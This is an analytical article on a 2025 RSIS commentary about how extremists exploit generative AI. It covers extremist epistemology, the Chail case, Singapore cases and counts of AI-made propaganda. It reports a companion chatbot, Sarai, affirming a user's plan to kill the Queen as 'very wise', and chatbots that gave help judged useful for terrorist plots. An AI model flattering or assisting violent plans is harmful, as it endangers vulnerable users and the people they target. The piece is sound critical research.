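# Muhammad Haziq Jani on how extremists exploit generative AI

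## The author and the 2025 commentary

Muhammad Haziq Bin Jani works for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a think tank and graduate school at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He is a Senior Analyst in its Indonesia Programme and writes mostly about Islam, extremism and Indonesian politics. Of his published work, only *Battling Extremism* (2025) discusses artificial intelligence. It is a short essay on radicalisation by Mohamed Bin Ali, Sabariah Hussin and Haziq Jani, and AI is a small part of it.

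His other publications give a better idea of what he knows. A June 2026 copy of his RSIS profile lists nineteen publications going back to 2016. He and Syed Huzaifah Bin Othman Alkaff wrote a 2021 journal article on Salafism in Singapore (Salafis want to return Islam to the practice of its first generations). Two book chapters followed in 2025, one on extremist preachers and one on far-right extremism among Singaporean youths. A January 2024 paper covers hate speech and disinformation in Indonesia against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar. His other recent papers are about President Prabowo's foreign policy, Indonesia's new capital and its budget. None of the nineteen titles mentions AI.

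RSIS's records list nothing newer by him on the subject. He has no entry in its list of its own publications for 2026 or in its *External Publications for the Year*, both of which run to early July. His co-authors have continued to write about radicalisation without him. Others at RSIS have meanwhile written about AI at greater length. The July 2026 issue of *Counter Terrorist Trends and Analyses*, the journal of RSIS's terrorism research centre, ICPVTR, carries two articles on it. Muhammad Haniff Hassan's *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?* (2026) examines AI as an everyday source of answers for young people who once asked teachers or religious authorities. Kenneth Yeo's *When AI Agents Recruit* (2026) examines AI systems that can plan and carry out tasks in several stages.

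RSIS Commentaries are short policy essays that RSIS presents as timely analysis of current issues, with a notice that the views are the authors' alone. This one is a little over a thousand words long. Its three authors report no interviews, survey or data of their own; they link to court papers, press reports, government statements and two philosophers. The essay discusses AI in two paragraphs, part of a third about a British criminal case, and a few phrases among the recommendations. It mainly offers a theory of how people come to support violence, and its remarks on AI depend on that theory.

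### How the argument runs

Bin Ali and colleagues use *extremist epistemology* to mean the everyday habits by which extremists justify their beliefs and decide what to accept. This is a looser use of "epistemology" than the philosophical one, which means the theory of knowledge. In their view, jihadists and far-right conspiracy theorists settle what is true in much the same way, though they believe very different things.

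The process starts when someone spends time in a social media echo chamber or an ideological network and comes to trust only the people inside it. They dismiss outside evidence and accept what the group believes instead of working out what is true. Bin Ali and colleagues describe this as a loss of epistemic autonomy, the capacity to judge evidence for oneself. The result is epistemic closure, in which someone relies on a single narrative and rejects whatever contradicts it. An ideology then supplies a simple division of the world into good and evil and certainties about the future, such as martyrdom or a final triumph. To a person in that position, violence looks justified, and even necessary.

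The authors apply this to self-radicalisation, in which a person comes to support extremist violence mainly through material they find alone, usually online, without a recruiter. Singapore has detained such people under its Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial. The theory is an odd fit because it is about deferring to a group, and these people often had no group around them. Presumably a feed or a forum takes the group's place. The authors do not spell it out, but AI can also fill this role by repeating a narrative back to someone who has nobody else to do it.

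According to the 2025 commentary, three technologies can create "personalised, scalable systems of ideological affirmation": chatbots, which are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language; algorithmic curation, the automatic selection of what a user sees on a platform; and deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that show real people saying or doing things they did not. Current chatbots and deepfakes are generative AI, meaning software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Curation ranks existing material, and social media companies were doing it long before people had chatbots to talk to. The commentary's paragraphs on AI therefore cover both a new problem and a fairly old one without separating them.

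Bin Ali and colleagues write that exposure to extremist material does not by itself make anyone an extremist. They conclude that a shortage of good information cannot be the problem, because some people in Singapore radicalise despite credible religious education and plenty of interfaith outreach. If this is right, publishing more corrections will do little for people who have already decided not to believe the source.

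### The debt to Cassam and Bailey

Muhammad Haziq Jani credits the idea of a closed-minded worldview to two philosophers, Quassim Cassam of the University of Warwick and Olivia Bailey of the University of California, Berkeley. Each holds a more complicated view than the essay suggests.

The link for Cassam goes to his book *Extremism*. In a paper on the same theme, *The Vices and Virtues of Extremism* (2021), Cassam describes an extremist mindset made up of preoccupations, attitudes, emotions and ways of thinking. Extremists are preoccupied with purity and with their own persecution, which is usually imaginary. They refuse compromise, feel certain when they should have doubts, and do not care what their policies do to people. They hate and fear an out-group and pity themselves. They think in terms of catastrophe, utopia, apocalypse and conspiracy. An extremist need not have all of these elements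 but must have a reasonable number of them.

Closed-mindedness is one attitude on that long list. Cassam uses the term to mean a poor appreciation of other perspectives, strong intolerance of them, and a tendency to reject information that conflicts with one's existing beliefs. That is very close to epistemic closure. But he rejects the theory that extremism lies entirely in *how* a person believes. He points out that some liberals hold their core values as rigidly as any militant, and that it would be perverse to call them extremists if they have no obsession with purity or victimhood and do not hate their opponents. For Cassam, then, the content of the beliefs is part of what makes an extremist. Bin Ali and colleagues do mention content, in the binary morality and the promises of martyrdom, but they treat it as reinforcing the closure. They see the manner of believing as the "deeper and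 more fundamental issue", and Cassam's argument counts against that view.

Bailey's disagreement is about the word autonomy. In *Empathy, extremism, and epistemic autonomy* (2024), she distinguishes two things the word can cover, epistemic independence and epistemic receptivity. Epistemic independence is believing things for reasons one has assessed for oneself. She allows that extremists can be "fiercely" independent in this sense, but argues that they characteristically lack epistemic receptivity, a lack she attributes to a severe deficiency of empathy that leaves them unable to engage properly with how other people see and value things.

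The extremist in the RSIS essay has handed over his judgement to a group, while Bailey's may judge for himself all day and do it badly, like a conspiracy theorist arguing over documents. Deference cannot be the whole fault, since nobody checks most of what they believe, and a pupil who accepts a teacher's account of a war also relies on a trusted source. The extremist differs from the pupil in letting nothing from outside count. That is closer to a lack of receptivity, in Bailey's sense, than to the loss of independence that Bin Ali and colleagues lament, and the difference matters for remedies.

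### Germany, Indonesia and the question of cause

The essay uses examples from Britain, Germany and Indonesia to show that the pattern runs across ideologies. Only the British example, a man who talked with a chatbot for months before trying to kill Queen Elizabeth II, involves AI.

In 2022 the German authorities broke up a network of Reichsbürger that was plotting to overthrow the state. Reichsbürger deny that the modern German state is legitimate. For Bin Ali and colleagues, the plot demonstrated how disinformation and isolation from other views could lead to an organised attempt to overthrow a government. The case fits their theory, which is meant to cover all ideologies, because the plotters believed in a conspiracy that had nothing to do with Islam. But it is a weak test because they chose it for its outcome and didn't compare the plotters with people who share the Reichsbürger view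 of the state and never plot anything. Without that comparison, no one can tell whether closure set the plotters apart or something else did, such as leaders, money or access to weapons.

Indonesia supports the claim less well. The essay notes that the country had no large-scale attacks in 2023 and 2024, that the authorities still warn of active recruitment among the young, and that the counterterrorism agency BNPT and the communications ministry removed more than 180,000 pieces of radical content in 2024. The number of removals measures how much officials took down, not who read the material, what they made of it or whether they had stopped listening to anyone else. One could even read the figures the other way, as showing a great deal of extremist content and very little violence. (The quiet did not last. By January 2026, two RSIS researchers had published an article on the bombing of an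 Indonesian school, SMAN 72.) Indonesia may well have the problem that Bin Ali and colleagues describe, but the example includes no individual whose way of believing a reader could examine.

Both examples raise the question of whether closure causes radicalisation or is simply what radicalisation looks like. The essay treats it both ways. In one passage, radicalisation "occurs when individuals become epistemically locked in". Taken literally, that is a definition, so closure cannot explain why some Singaporeans radicalise despite good religious teaching. Calling them closed only repeats that they have radicalised. In the conclusion, online grievance comes first, closure hardens it, and violence becomes plausible. That is a reasonable causal claim, but it means that grievance starts the process and closure keeps a person from turning back.

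Someone may also join a movement first, out of anger or loneliness, and shut out contrary evidence afterwards to protect that commitment. Cassam raises a similar worry, that extremist ideologies may attract only people who already have the mindset. He mentions research that ties support for violence to sadism and psychopathy, expects that there are many routes into extremism, and concludes that "the jury is still out" on how people acquire the mindset. He also cites a finding by the psychologist Gerard Saucier and colleagues that fanatical thinking patterns are fairly common in the general population. Because terrorist violence is rare, these patterns cannot on their own identify the few people who will attack. Researchers would have to follow people over time to find out whether their minds closed before or after they took up the cause, and Bin Ali and colleagues cite no such study. Their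 account works better as a description of people who are already radical, and as a guess at what keeps them radical.

The RSIS essay arguably improves on Cassam's book by explaining how people become extremists mainly in terms of groups and networks. *Mindsets and Narratives*, a reply to the book, criticizes its account of that process as "predominantly individualistic."

### The five remedies

The essay ends with five recommendations. Schools should teach critical thinking and digital skills, including how to detect AI-generated manipulation. Religious, civic and cultural leaders should make dialogue and open inquiry an ordinary part of life. Technology companies should extend moderation to encrypted and fringe spaces. Governments should cooperate across borders. States should continue to rehabilitate people who have already radicalised.

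Education follows most directly from the diagnosis, and Cassam proposes something similar. He would train people to ask routinely whether a claim is true and what evidence supports it, though he says that whether such teaching works is an empirical question. Bailey's argument gives a reason to doubt that it does, since a fiercely independent extremist already asks those questions of everyone outside the movement. If extremists lack receptivity, the second remedy looks more promising, because Bin Ali and colleagues want community leaders to foster dialogue and empathy. But people who have closed themselves off are the least likely to take part, and by the essay's own account outreach in Singapore has not reached everyone.

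The essay's proposal on platform accountability is hard to reconcile with the rest of its argument. It argues that deleting content is not enough, then calls for more moderation on encrypted services and fringe platforms, where moderation is hardest. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The company can act if someone in the chat reports it, or it can scan messages on users' phones, which means inspecting everyone's private conversations to find a few harmful ones. Fringe platforms often lack the staff or the will to moderate. The proposal also doesn't address chatbots, which are central to the essay's British example. Other users and social media moderators don't see a person's conversation with a chatbot, so any safeguard has to come from the company that runs it. The essay sets out no specific duty for such companies.

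International cooperation is sensible but has little to do with the theory. The authors' model for it is Indonesia's cybersecurity partnership with the Netherlands, and they do not explain how that would change the way people form beliefs.

The case for rehabilitation does follow if closure is reversible. Bin Ali and colleagues write that programmes in Indonesia, Singapore and Europe show that it is, but they give no figures. Two of the three have first-hand knowledge of rehabilitation. Mohamed Bin Ali co-chairs Singapore's Religious Rehabilitation Group, whose religious teachers counsel detainees, and Sabariah Hussin is a member. Their roles also give them a stake in whether it works, so the claim needs outside evaluation before it can be taken as settled. The essay's author note lists no such affiliation for Haziq Jani.

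Official advice has since included some of the same ideas. On 17 November 2026, Zaqy Mohamad, Singapore's Acting Minister-in-charge of Muslim Affairs, spoke at a youth forum on online extremism. Six of that year's eight new Internal Security Act cases involved people aged 20 or younger. AsiaOne's *Do not outsource your judgement to a machine* (2026) takes its headline from the speech. Zaqy warned that algorithms can keep feeding users material that confirms their anger and narrows their view. He told his audience to "Recognise, Reflect, Respond" by asking who made a piece of content and why, checking its source and context before sharing it, and not spreading harmful material even to condemn it.

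That is epistemic autonomy in plain words, except that Bin Ali and colleagues worry mainly about people who surrender their judgement to a group, while Zaqy also meant people who surrender it to software. He also went further than they do on motive, saying that extremist groups prey on people who feel isolated by offering to understand them, and that a genuine sense of belonging can counter this. Much of his practical advice was therefore about friends: noticing when one of them is drifting, listening before judging, telling a trusted adult, and immediately reporting any talk of hurting people.

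## Chatbots that confirm a user's extremist beliefs

Bin Ali and colleagues write that AI can create "personalised, scalable systems of ideological affirmation", but they don't explain how. With a chatbot, the process would go roughly like this. A young man writes that his people are under attack and nobody cares. The chatbot sympathises and agrees. The next night he returns with a stronger version that blames somebody, and the chatbot agrees again. Nobody challenges him, as a friend or a stranger in a comment section might. After a few weeks he has read hundreds of messages confirming his view, all prompted by things he typed himself.

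The affirmation is personalised because the replies follow his own words. It is scalable because one company's product can hold such conversations with any number of people at once, which no human recruiter can do. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Kenneth Yeo compares chatbots with Muhammad Wanndy Mohamed Jedi, a Malaysian member of the jihadist organisation Islamic State (IS). Wanndy won over sympathisers on Facebook and Telegram in 2015 and 2016 with an informal manner and a claim to religious authority. One of Yeo's sources on him is a 2016 article by Haziq Jani. Recruiting this way takes a lot of work. Yeo argues that chatbots reduce that work, and that they are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or reinforce what they already think.

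Algorithmic feeds can also narrow what a person sees, but they only rank existing posts, which other people can see and dispute and the company can remove for everyone at once. A chatbot writes a new reply when the user asks, and only that user reads it. A feed can also show a cause to someone who wasn't looking for it, while a chatbot mostly responds to what the user brings up. One would therefore expect feeds to matter more at the start of radicalisation and chatbots later on.

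These exchanges are a hard problem for the police because they are private. A conversation between a lone person and a chatbot is difficult to detect, according to an analysis from ICCT, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in the Netherlands. Keeping AI away from known terrorists would not prevent these exchanges either, because no known terrorist has to take part.

### Jaswant Singh Chail and Sarai

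The commentary's one example of the loop is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19 when police arrested him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he told the officer he was there to kill the Queen. Bin Ali and colleagues write that he had spent "months" talking to a chatbot named Sarai on Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and that the chatbot reportedly affirmed his violent intentions.

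Chail had been using Replika for about three weeks when he was arrested. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), he joined on 2 December 2021, 23 days before the arrest. It is easy to think the relationship lasted longer, because one of the psychiatrists in the case placed it in "the last months before the offence", and Chail himself believed that the app and a female voice he had heard since childhood were the same person. According to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*, the court heard that he and the chatbot, Sarai, exchanged more than 5,000 messages, or over 200 a day, and talked almost every night between 8 and 22 December.

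The correction matters because most of the plot was in place before Chail opened the app. The idea, the motive and the weapon did not come from Sarai. Chail told the prosecution's psychiatrist that he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several branches of the armed forces, and he later admitted that some of the applications were meant to get him near the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", and on 9 November he bought the crossbow.

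The chatbot encouraged him. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. According to the BBC, it answered, "Absolutely I do." On the 13th he asked if it thought he was mad, delusional or insecure, and it said no. On the 17th he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It called this "very wise" and, when he asked why, complimented him on his training. On the 22nd he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right.

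Sarai called the assassination wise, but it also sent Chail messages that worked against the plan. On 11 December, when Chail said that he would probably die, Sarai answered that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He later told the police that he had remembered those words while hiding in the grounds, realised that he was not a killer, and walked up to the officer to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. Valentina Pitardi, a University of Surrey researcher who has studied Replika, told the BBC that AI friends always agree with their users. The evidence heard in court suggests that the program was less consistent, answering each message warmly without steadily taking account of where the conversation was heading. According to the ICCT analysis, the qualities that make AI an accelerant of radicalisation also suit it to counter-radicalisation,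 and Chail's case is a small, accidental example.

Chail's mental health makes the case even harder to generalise from. The three psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about it. Two of them, who had treated him at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, thought he had been psychotic. The prosecution's expert thought he was a lonely, angry and purposeless teenager who knew he was talking to software. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day, probably no earlier than September, and that he was deluded in believing he was reaching an angel through the chatbot. Hilliard also found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and was not caused by it. The experts disagreed less about the chatbot's influence. One of the Broadmoor psychiatrists thought Chail's loneliness and depression left him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement, and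 the prosecution's expert thought it may have strengthened his intentions.

Chail's case offers some support for the theory of epistemic closure. His journal records that he was lying to nearly everyone except Sarai, the chatbot, so nobody else could challenge his beliefs. When he asked sceptical questions, including whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming, it told him that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him that their love was real. Hilliard saw merit in the argument that Chail tested reality and then refused to accept the results. That refusal looks a good deal like closure, but psychosis explains it at least as well as an extremist's way of deciding what is true does.

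Chail pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. In October 2023 Hilliard sentenced him to nine years in custody and five more on licence, under a hybrid order that kept him in Broadmoor until he was well enough for prison.

Chail downloaded Replika, a commercial product sold as a caring companion, named the character himself, and brought his own ideology, a mixture of anti-colonial grievance and *Star Wars*. No extremist group was involved, and he wrote that he was an assassin, not a terrorist. According to GNET (2025), Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, takes the popularity of sex chatbots as a sign that deliberately designed terrorist chatbots could create a new route into radicalisation. Chail's case shows that an ordinary companion app can confirm a violent plan even if nobody designed it to.

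### What the Singapore cases involve

The commentary also describes three Singaporean youths, aged 14 to 21, as moving from hateful material on YouTube and extremist forums to planning attacks on mosques and ethnic communities. Bin Ali and colleagues discuss them just before the paragraph on AI, but do not name them or say that AI played any role. The description may not fit all three. The Internal Security Department's *Singapore Terrorism Threat Assessment Report 2025* (2025) describes the 21-year-old as a lift mechanic who was preparing to travel to Gaza or the Middle East to fight, and lists the 14-year-old among the cases about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Two other youths, aged 17 and 18, had made the plans against Muslims in Singapore.

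Better examples were available in that report, which the department, Singapore's domestic security agency, had published six weeks before the commentary came out. Three of its cases do involve chatbots, and The Week's *Singapore warns of elevated terror threat amid rising extremist ideologies* (2025) covered two of them. A 17-year-old IS supporter, detained in September 2024, had a chatbot write his oath of allegiance. Another 17-year-old, a far-right extremist detained in March 2025, used one to look for instructions on making ammunition. In the third case, a 15-year-old girl took an online oath of allegiance to what the department calls an ISIS chatbot. In February 2025 she received a Restriction Order, which limits a person's activities without detaining them.

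None of the three is a clear case of the loop. The first boy used a chatbot as a writing tool and the second as a search engine, and both had already made up their minds. The IS supporter told investigators that he came to the group through online material on armed jihad and social media channels carrying news of jihadist conflicts. This fits the guess that feeds and channels, the older problem, matter more at the beginning. The girl's case is the most suggestive, since her chatbot at least carried the group's name. But she had become a supporter within weeks of consuming IS propaganda, and she also had people to affirm her, through online romances with foreign IS supporters. In its account of her case, the department does not say who built the chatbot or how it worked.

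Yeo overstates these cases. He writes that in 2024 Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to IS "following extensive interactions with chatbots". The department describes one boy detained that year, who used a chatbot to draft an oath, and a girl who was given an order in 2025 but not detained. It mentions no extensive interactions in either case. Yeo's further claim that chatbots were not the primary source of anyone's radicalisation is better supported.

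The department had no indication that anyone had used AI or 3D printing in an attack plot in Singapore, but it saw "an emerging trend" of such technologies in youth cases. The distinction is thin, because the boy looking for ammunition had made extensive preparations to shoot Muslims at five mosques. Presumably his case did not count as an attack plot because he never obtained a gun. A separate leaflet from the Internal Security Department (2025) lists what terrorists can do with AI, including planning attacks and producing personalised recruitment messages at scale. These uses involve committed extremists targeting others, whereas a user can fall into the loop alone.

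CNA's *ISD warns terrorism threat to Singapore remains high* (2026) also reported the high share of young people in the 2026 cases, but that share does not show how many of them used a chatbot or for what purpose.

### Asking the chatbots directly

In *Can AI Systems Radicalise Users?*, Muhammad Haniff Hassan examined what chatbots tell people who ask about Islam and politics. He put 25 questions to 13 general systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and to five systems built for Islamic questions. He also questioned a character modelled on Sayyid Qutb, the Islamist thinker whose books jihadists often quote, on Character.AI, a site where users design their own chatbots.

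Twelve of the questions were about Islamism, which Hassan defines as the modern ideology of organising society, law and government on Islamic principles. The other thirteen were about jihadism, which treats jihad as permission for violence, including terrorism. One question asked whether a Muslim citizen of Singapore should join armed jihad for the Palestinians. Hassan worded the questions neutrally, asked them in English, and did not follow up.

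Every system, including the Qutb character, rejected jihadism and the deliberate targeting of civilians. They differed on Islamism. The general systems described it as a contested strand of political thought and raised concerns about authoritarianism and human rights. Usul was the only Islamic system to endorse it outright. It called an Islamic state a religious obligation but denied that violence was needed to build one. The Qutb character also endorsed Islamism, and more systematically, although Character.AI in its ordinary mode stayed neutral. Character.AI's safeguards stopped Hassan from creating characters based on Osama bin Laden and two other jihadist leaders.

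Hassan concludes that these systems do not currently appear to draw people into jihadism. Two of the Islamic systems, Muslim Assistant and Islamic Scholar, are customised versions of ChatGPT, so the agreement among the nineteen systems is slightly weaker evidence than their number suggests. It is still good evidence that a curious teenager who asks a mainstream chatbot whether he must go and fight will be told no.

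Chail announced who he was and sought approval, night after night, from a character he had come to love. Hassan's single, neutral questions leave out what would make a loop, including the grievance, the relationship and the return visits. He describes his results as snapshots and recommends repeating the same questions over time, which would show whether the answers are stable but not whether a user could change them by pressing the chatbot. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a report on chatbots and companions by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, calls for a more relevant test of how systems behave in longer conversations that escalate. It also recommends responses that go beyond refusing to answer or closing the account. Chail's case suggests why, since a man who has told the truth only to his chatbot may have nobody else to tell once the company shuts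 it off.

Hassan's finding about the Qutb character is closest to what worries Bin Ali and colleagues. Hassan says that Islamism is neither inherently extremist nor a path to violence, but he worries that a persona which presents one reading of Islam as the only authentic one could gradually narrow what a user is willing to consider. That would be a mild form of closure, which a user could choose by picking a character.

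### Plots and recruiters

The strongest evidence that extremists use chatbots is about preparing attacks. In ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb*, published in October 2026, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova report at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. They analyse twelve plots in which chatbots supported the plotters. They deliberately focus on operations, so the cases can show people using AI to plan violence but were not chosen to show how those people came to want it. They also cite Cambridge researchers' interviews with militants from Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who were using chatbots to improve their operations. One quotation is "[they] use it a lot."

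These findings are in tension with Hassan's. The ICCT review cites a test by Tech Against Terrorism in which about a third of 27 AI models gave answers that the testers judged helpful to terrorist activity. A system can condemn jihadism when asked for its view and still help a user who asks it to perform a task. The condemnation is irrelevant to someone who is already convinced, like the two boys in Singapore.

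Yeo writes that there is currently no evidence of organised use of chatbots for radicalisation, though the girl's IS chatbot could be an example if the group or its supporters built it. His main argument is a forecast about AI agents, which can use digital tools and hand parts of a task to other agents. He imagines "agentic proselytisers" that would look for vulnerable people online, approach them under invented identities, build trust, and steer them into private extremist communities. Extremists would send these agents to find people like Chail, who had to find Sarai himself.

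Yeo is inconsistent about how close lone actors are to using such agents. His introduction describes this use as "no longer merely a theoretical possibility", while his conclusion lists what would still have to happen before the agents became technically feasible. He argues that AI is already persuasive enough, but that to make first contact an agent would need social media accounts and a believable way to start a conversation with a stranger.

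Jani wants laws against unsolicited outreach by AI agents, whether or not it is harmful, and he wants platforms to tie each online persona to a human being. The laws would also prohibit much ordinary marketing, and an extremist running his own agent would ignore them. The platform requirement would take anonymity away from dissidents and abuse victims unless platforms made exceptions for them. Neither measure would have affected Chail, who contacted the chatbot first.

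## AI-generated propaganda and the count of 5,000 items

Extremists were making propaganda with generative AI well before Yeo imagined agents that recruit. Bin Ali and colleagues cover it in three sentences, each with its own source: a count of AI-made items by Tech Against Terrorism, a warning from Danish intelligence and an analysis by ICCT. The count, more than 5,000 items in 2023, is their only figure for AI, and they say it reveals "the scale of experimentation underway." Extremists were experimenting, but the scale can't be judged from this count.

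### What Tech Against Terrorism counted

Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-backed organisation that tracks how terrorists use the internet, published its findings in early November 2023, about a year after ChatGPT came out. *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, the page announcing them, describes an archive of more than 5,000 AI-made items "shared in terrorist and violent extremist spaces." That could include items extremists reposted but did not make, such as a picture a stranger made as a joke. The briefing itself, which the commentary links to, describes the items as produced by extremists, so Bin Ali and colleagues had some basis for calling them "AI-generated extremist content". Because the two descriptions differ, it is unclear how many of the 5,000 items extremists made.

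The period the count covers is also unclear. Neither the announcement nor Tech Against Terrorism's explainer, *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, gives a start date, a breakdown by ideology or format, or the test analysts used to decide whether an item was AI-made. The commentary's "in 2023" is correct for when the organisation reported the items, but some may be older.

Four examples accompany the figure. A pro-IS technical support group wrote a guide to using ChatGPT securely. A channel on a messaging app shared racist, antisemitic and pro-Nazi images, allegedly made with an ordinary app from Google's store. An IS supporter claimed to have transcribed and translated a leadership message with an open-source tool. A propaganda outlet that supports al-Qaeda based its posters on pictures that were very probably AI-made. All four examples involve supporters or sympathisers rather than the official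 media of IS or al-Qaeda. Tech Against Terrorism called this "tentative experimentation" and added in its explainer that people were using AI chiefly to speed up work they already did themselves.

Later writers have credited the work of some of these supporters to IS itself. Nelu (2024), in *Exploitation of Generative AI by Terrorist Groups*, does this with the ChatGPT guide. For the translation, Tech Against Terrorism found one enthusiast who said he had used a transcription program. Yeo instead credits it to the al-Furqan Foundation, an IS media outlet, and takes it as a sign that transnational groups have begun experimenting. If he were right, an organisation with an editorial staff and a worldwide audience would have changed how it works.

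The archive held over 20,000 items in 2024, according to Tech Against Terrorism's *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors*, so the commentary's figure of 5,000 was already out of date when it appeared in September 2025. An archive's total only rises, and it rises faster when analysts look harder or get better at recognising AI-made pictures. Extremists were probably also making more as the tools became cheaper and easier to use, but the totals don't show how much each contributed to the growth.

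A Middle East Institute study from March 2024 gave a much calmer reading of the same 2023 findings. It found "relatively few indications" that terrorists were exploiting generative AI, and described this as unsurprising because the tools were so new. The count of 5,000 items makes the problem sound larger than the four tentative examples do.

### Why Indonesia's removals are not the total

Calculating AI's share of extremist content requires a count of all such content from the same places and period as the 5,000 AI-generated items. Tech Against Terrorism gives no such total, and it calls the 5,000 a fraction even of the AI-made material online. The commentary also says that Indonesia removed about 180,000 items in 2024. Dividing 5,000 by that number gives a little under 3 per cent, but the result is meaningless because the 180,000 is not the total needed.

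According to ANTARA (2024), Indonesia's national news agency, the 180,954 items counted by Indonesian officials promoted radicalism, intolerance or extremism, and most were propaganda from networks affiliated with IS and three Indonesian organisations. ANTARA's report does not mention AI. Nearly half of the items, 86,203, were on Instagram, and only 4,751 were on Telegram. Tech Against Terrorism searched extremist channels, and it believes that messaging apps hold far more AI-made material than it has archived. The two counts therefore cover different material, different years and mostly different platforms, and the Indonesian count covers a single country.

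Indonesia's own totals also vary too widely to serve as a baseline. BNPT, the counterterrorism agency, found 2,670 items in 2023, according to VOI's *Monitoring Social Media For Spreading Forbidden Ideology, BNPT Finds 2,670 Radicalism Content*. The 2024 figure is 68 times as high. For 2025, ANTARA reported 21,199, counted by a task force from several ministries and agencies. These swings probably reflect changes in who was counting and what they included, rather than changes in how much extremists produced. If the 2023 total were used, since it is from the same year as the count of 5,000, AI-generated items would make up 187 per cent of all extremist content.

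Counting items will probably become even less useful. Platforms recognise known extremist files by a hash, a short code computed from the file, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database through which companies share these codes. Tech Against Terrorism fears that extremists could turn a single image into thousands of slightly different ones, which such systems may fail to match. Yeo adds that near-identical copies could swamp the database. They would also swamp an archive, where ten thousand versions of one poster would look like a huge rise in propaganda.

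### The Danish warning

Bin Ali and colleagues write that Danish intelligence has noted that AI-generated content "circulates through memes and coded language", which makes it harder to detect and more likely to reach vulnerable young people. They link to a 2024 threat assessment and a news agency's story about a later warning. The story is probably based on *Onlineplatforme og ekstremistiske miljøer i Danmark*, a March 2025 analysis of online platforms and extremist circles by PET, Denmark's security and intelligence service.

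PET discusses memes, coded language and AI, but mostly separately. Extremists use memes, emojis and number codes in the first stage of recruitment, to hint at their ideas on big open platforms such as TikTok and YouTube. They later invite anyone who shows interest into closed groups with less moderation. These codes don't require AI; the far right uses 88 for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. PET judged that extremists were using AI mainly to translate material and to make images and video.

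PET warns that generative AI can disguise extremist symbols inside innocent-looking pictures, which makes moderation harder. This gives the commentary some basis, but it presents one possible use of AI as the way AI-made content generally spreads. News coverage may have encouraged this. In Ukranews' *Extremists start to actively recruit young people through social networks*, a PET official talks about messages disguised as memes and then about how much easier AI has made it to produce such content in any language, and a reader could easily conflate the two. Both PET and Ukranews also say that the findings did not change the overall terrorist threat to Denmark, but the commentary leaves this out.

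PET is more helpful on what happens to an item after someone posts it, which the 5,000 figure doesn't measure. Platforms steer users towards material like what they have looked for before, and extremists attach popular hashtags and songs to their posts to reach people who never searched for them. But PET also thinks that users often dismiss extremist posts by scrolling past without reporting them, so the posts stay online for longer. A post can therefore reach many people and persuade none of them, and a count of posts would measure neither its reach nor its effect. PET worries that people who see this material often enough may come to find it normal. To test that, researchers would need to know what particular people saw and how their views changed afterwards.

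### What ICCT was worried about

The commentary's third source is ICCT's *The Radicalization (and Counter-radicalization) Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, from 2024. Bin Ali and colleagues report that it warned of AI's "dual potential", both for recruitment, micro-targeting and disinformation and for counter-radicalisation and simulating interventions. Their description of the counter-radicalisation uses is accurate. The analysis proposes training chatbots to imitate how radicalised people think and testing counter-messages on them, so that any message that backfires does so on a program rather than a person.

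The first half misses the main point. ICCT's analysis notes that most writing on terrorists and AI is about propaganda, and argues that the ELIZA effect is a "more insidious and likely threat". This effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, is the tendency to credit a computer program with empathy or motives. The danger on this view is an attachment like Chail's to Sarai, with no terrorist group involved. Such an attachment is much closer to the commentary's theory of closure than micro-targeting is, and Bin Ali and colleagues could have given it far more attention.

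"Micro-targeting" is also their word. ICCT writes that "it is not difficult to imagine" the Afghan-based branch of IS, which already publishes in more than a dozen languages, using AI to tailor propaganda to different ethnic, national and linguistic groups. It uses "hyper-personalized" only for messages against terrorism. PET also treats material aimed at specific audiences as a longer-term prospect, and Tech Against Terrorism lists personalised propaganda among things that extremists could do. These sources therefore support the "scalable" part of the commentary's "personalised, scalable systems", at least for production, but personalised propaganda was still a forecast.

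### Pictures, presenters and voices

Image generators let people who can't draw or edit photographs produce many pictures, each in seconds. This suits the far right especially well. Yeo observes that far-right extremists are generally less organised than jihadists and have long used memes to draw people in, so their lack of a media department matters little. The neo-Nazi channel in Tech Against Terrorism's findings is the clearest early case, and its images came from users, not from a party or a named group. Nelu mentions far-right figures who wrote a guide to making extremist memes with AI. On the jihadist side, a supporting outlet made the al-Qaeda posters.

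Southeast Asia also has a problem with borrowed extremist imagery, which began before these tools. Yeo notes that other ethnic supremacist movements have adopted white-supremacist imagery, and he cites research on far-right memes among the region's TikTok users. AI makes it easier to redraw such images for a local audience.

A fake photograph works differently from a meme because people may take it as evidence. Nelu describes pictures from the war in Gaza of wounded babies and young people, apparently manipulated with generative AI. She also describes images and videos of Israeli soldiers in nappies, apparently made by a Hamas-affiliated group, though she doesn't say how anyone established who made them. Under the commentary's theory, a convincing fake should matter most to someone still making up his mind, since a person who has already shut out contrary evidence needs no more proof. Fakes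 could still give that second person a reason to dismiss genuine photographs.

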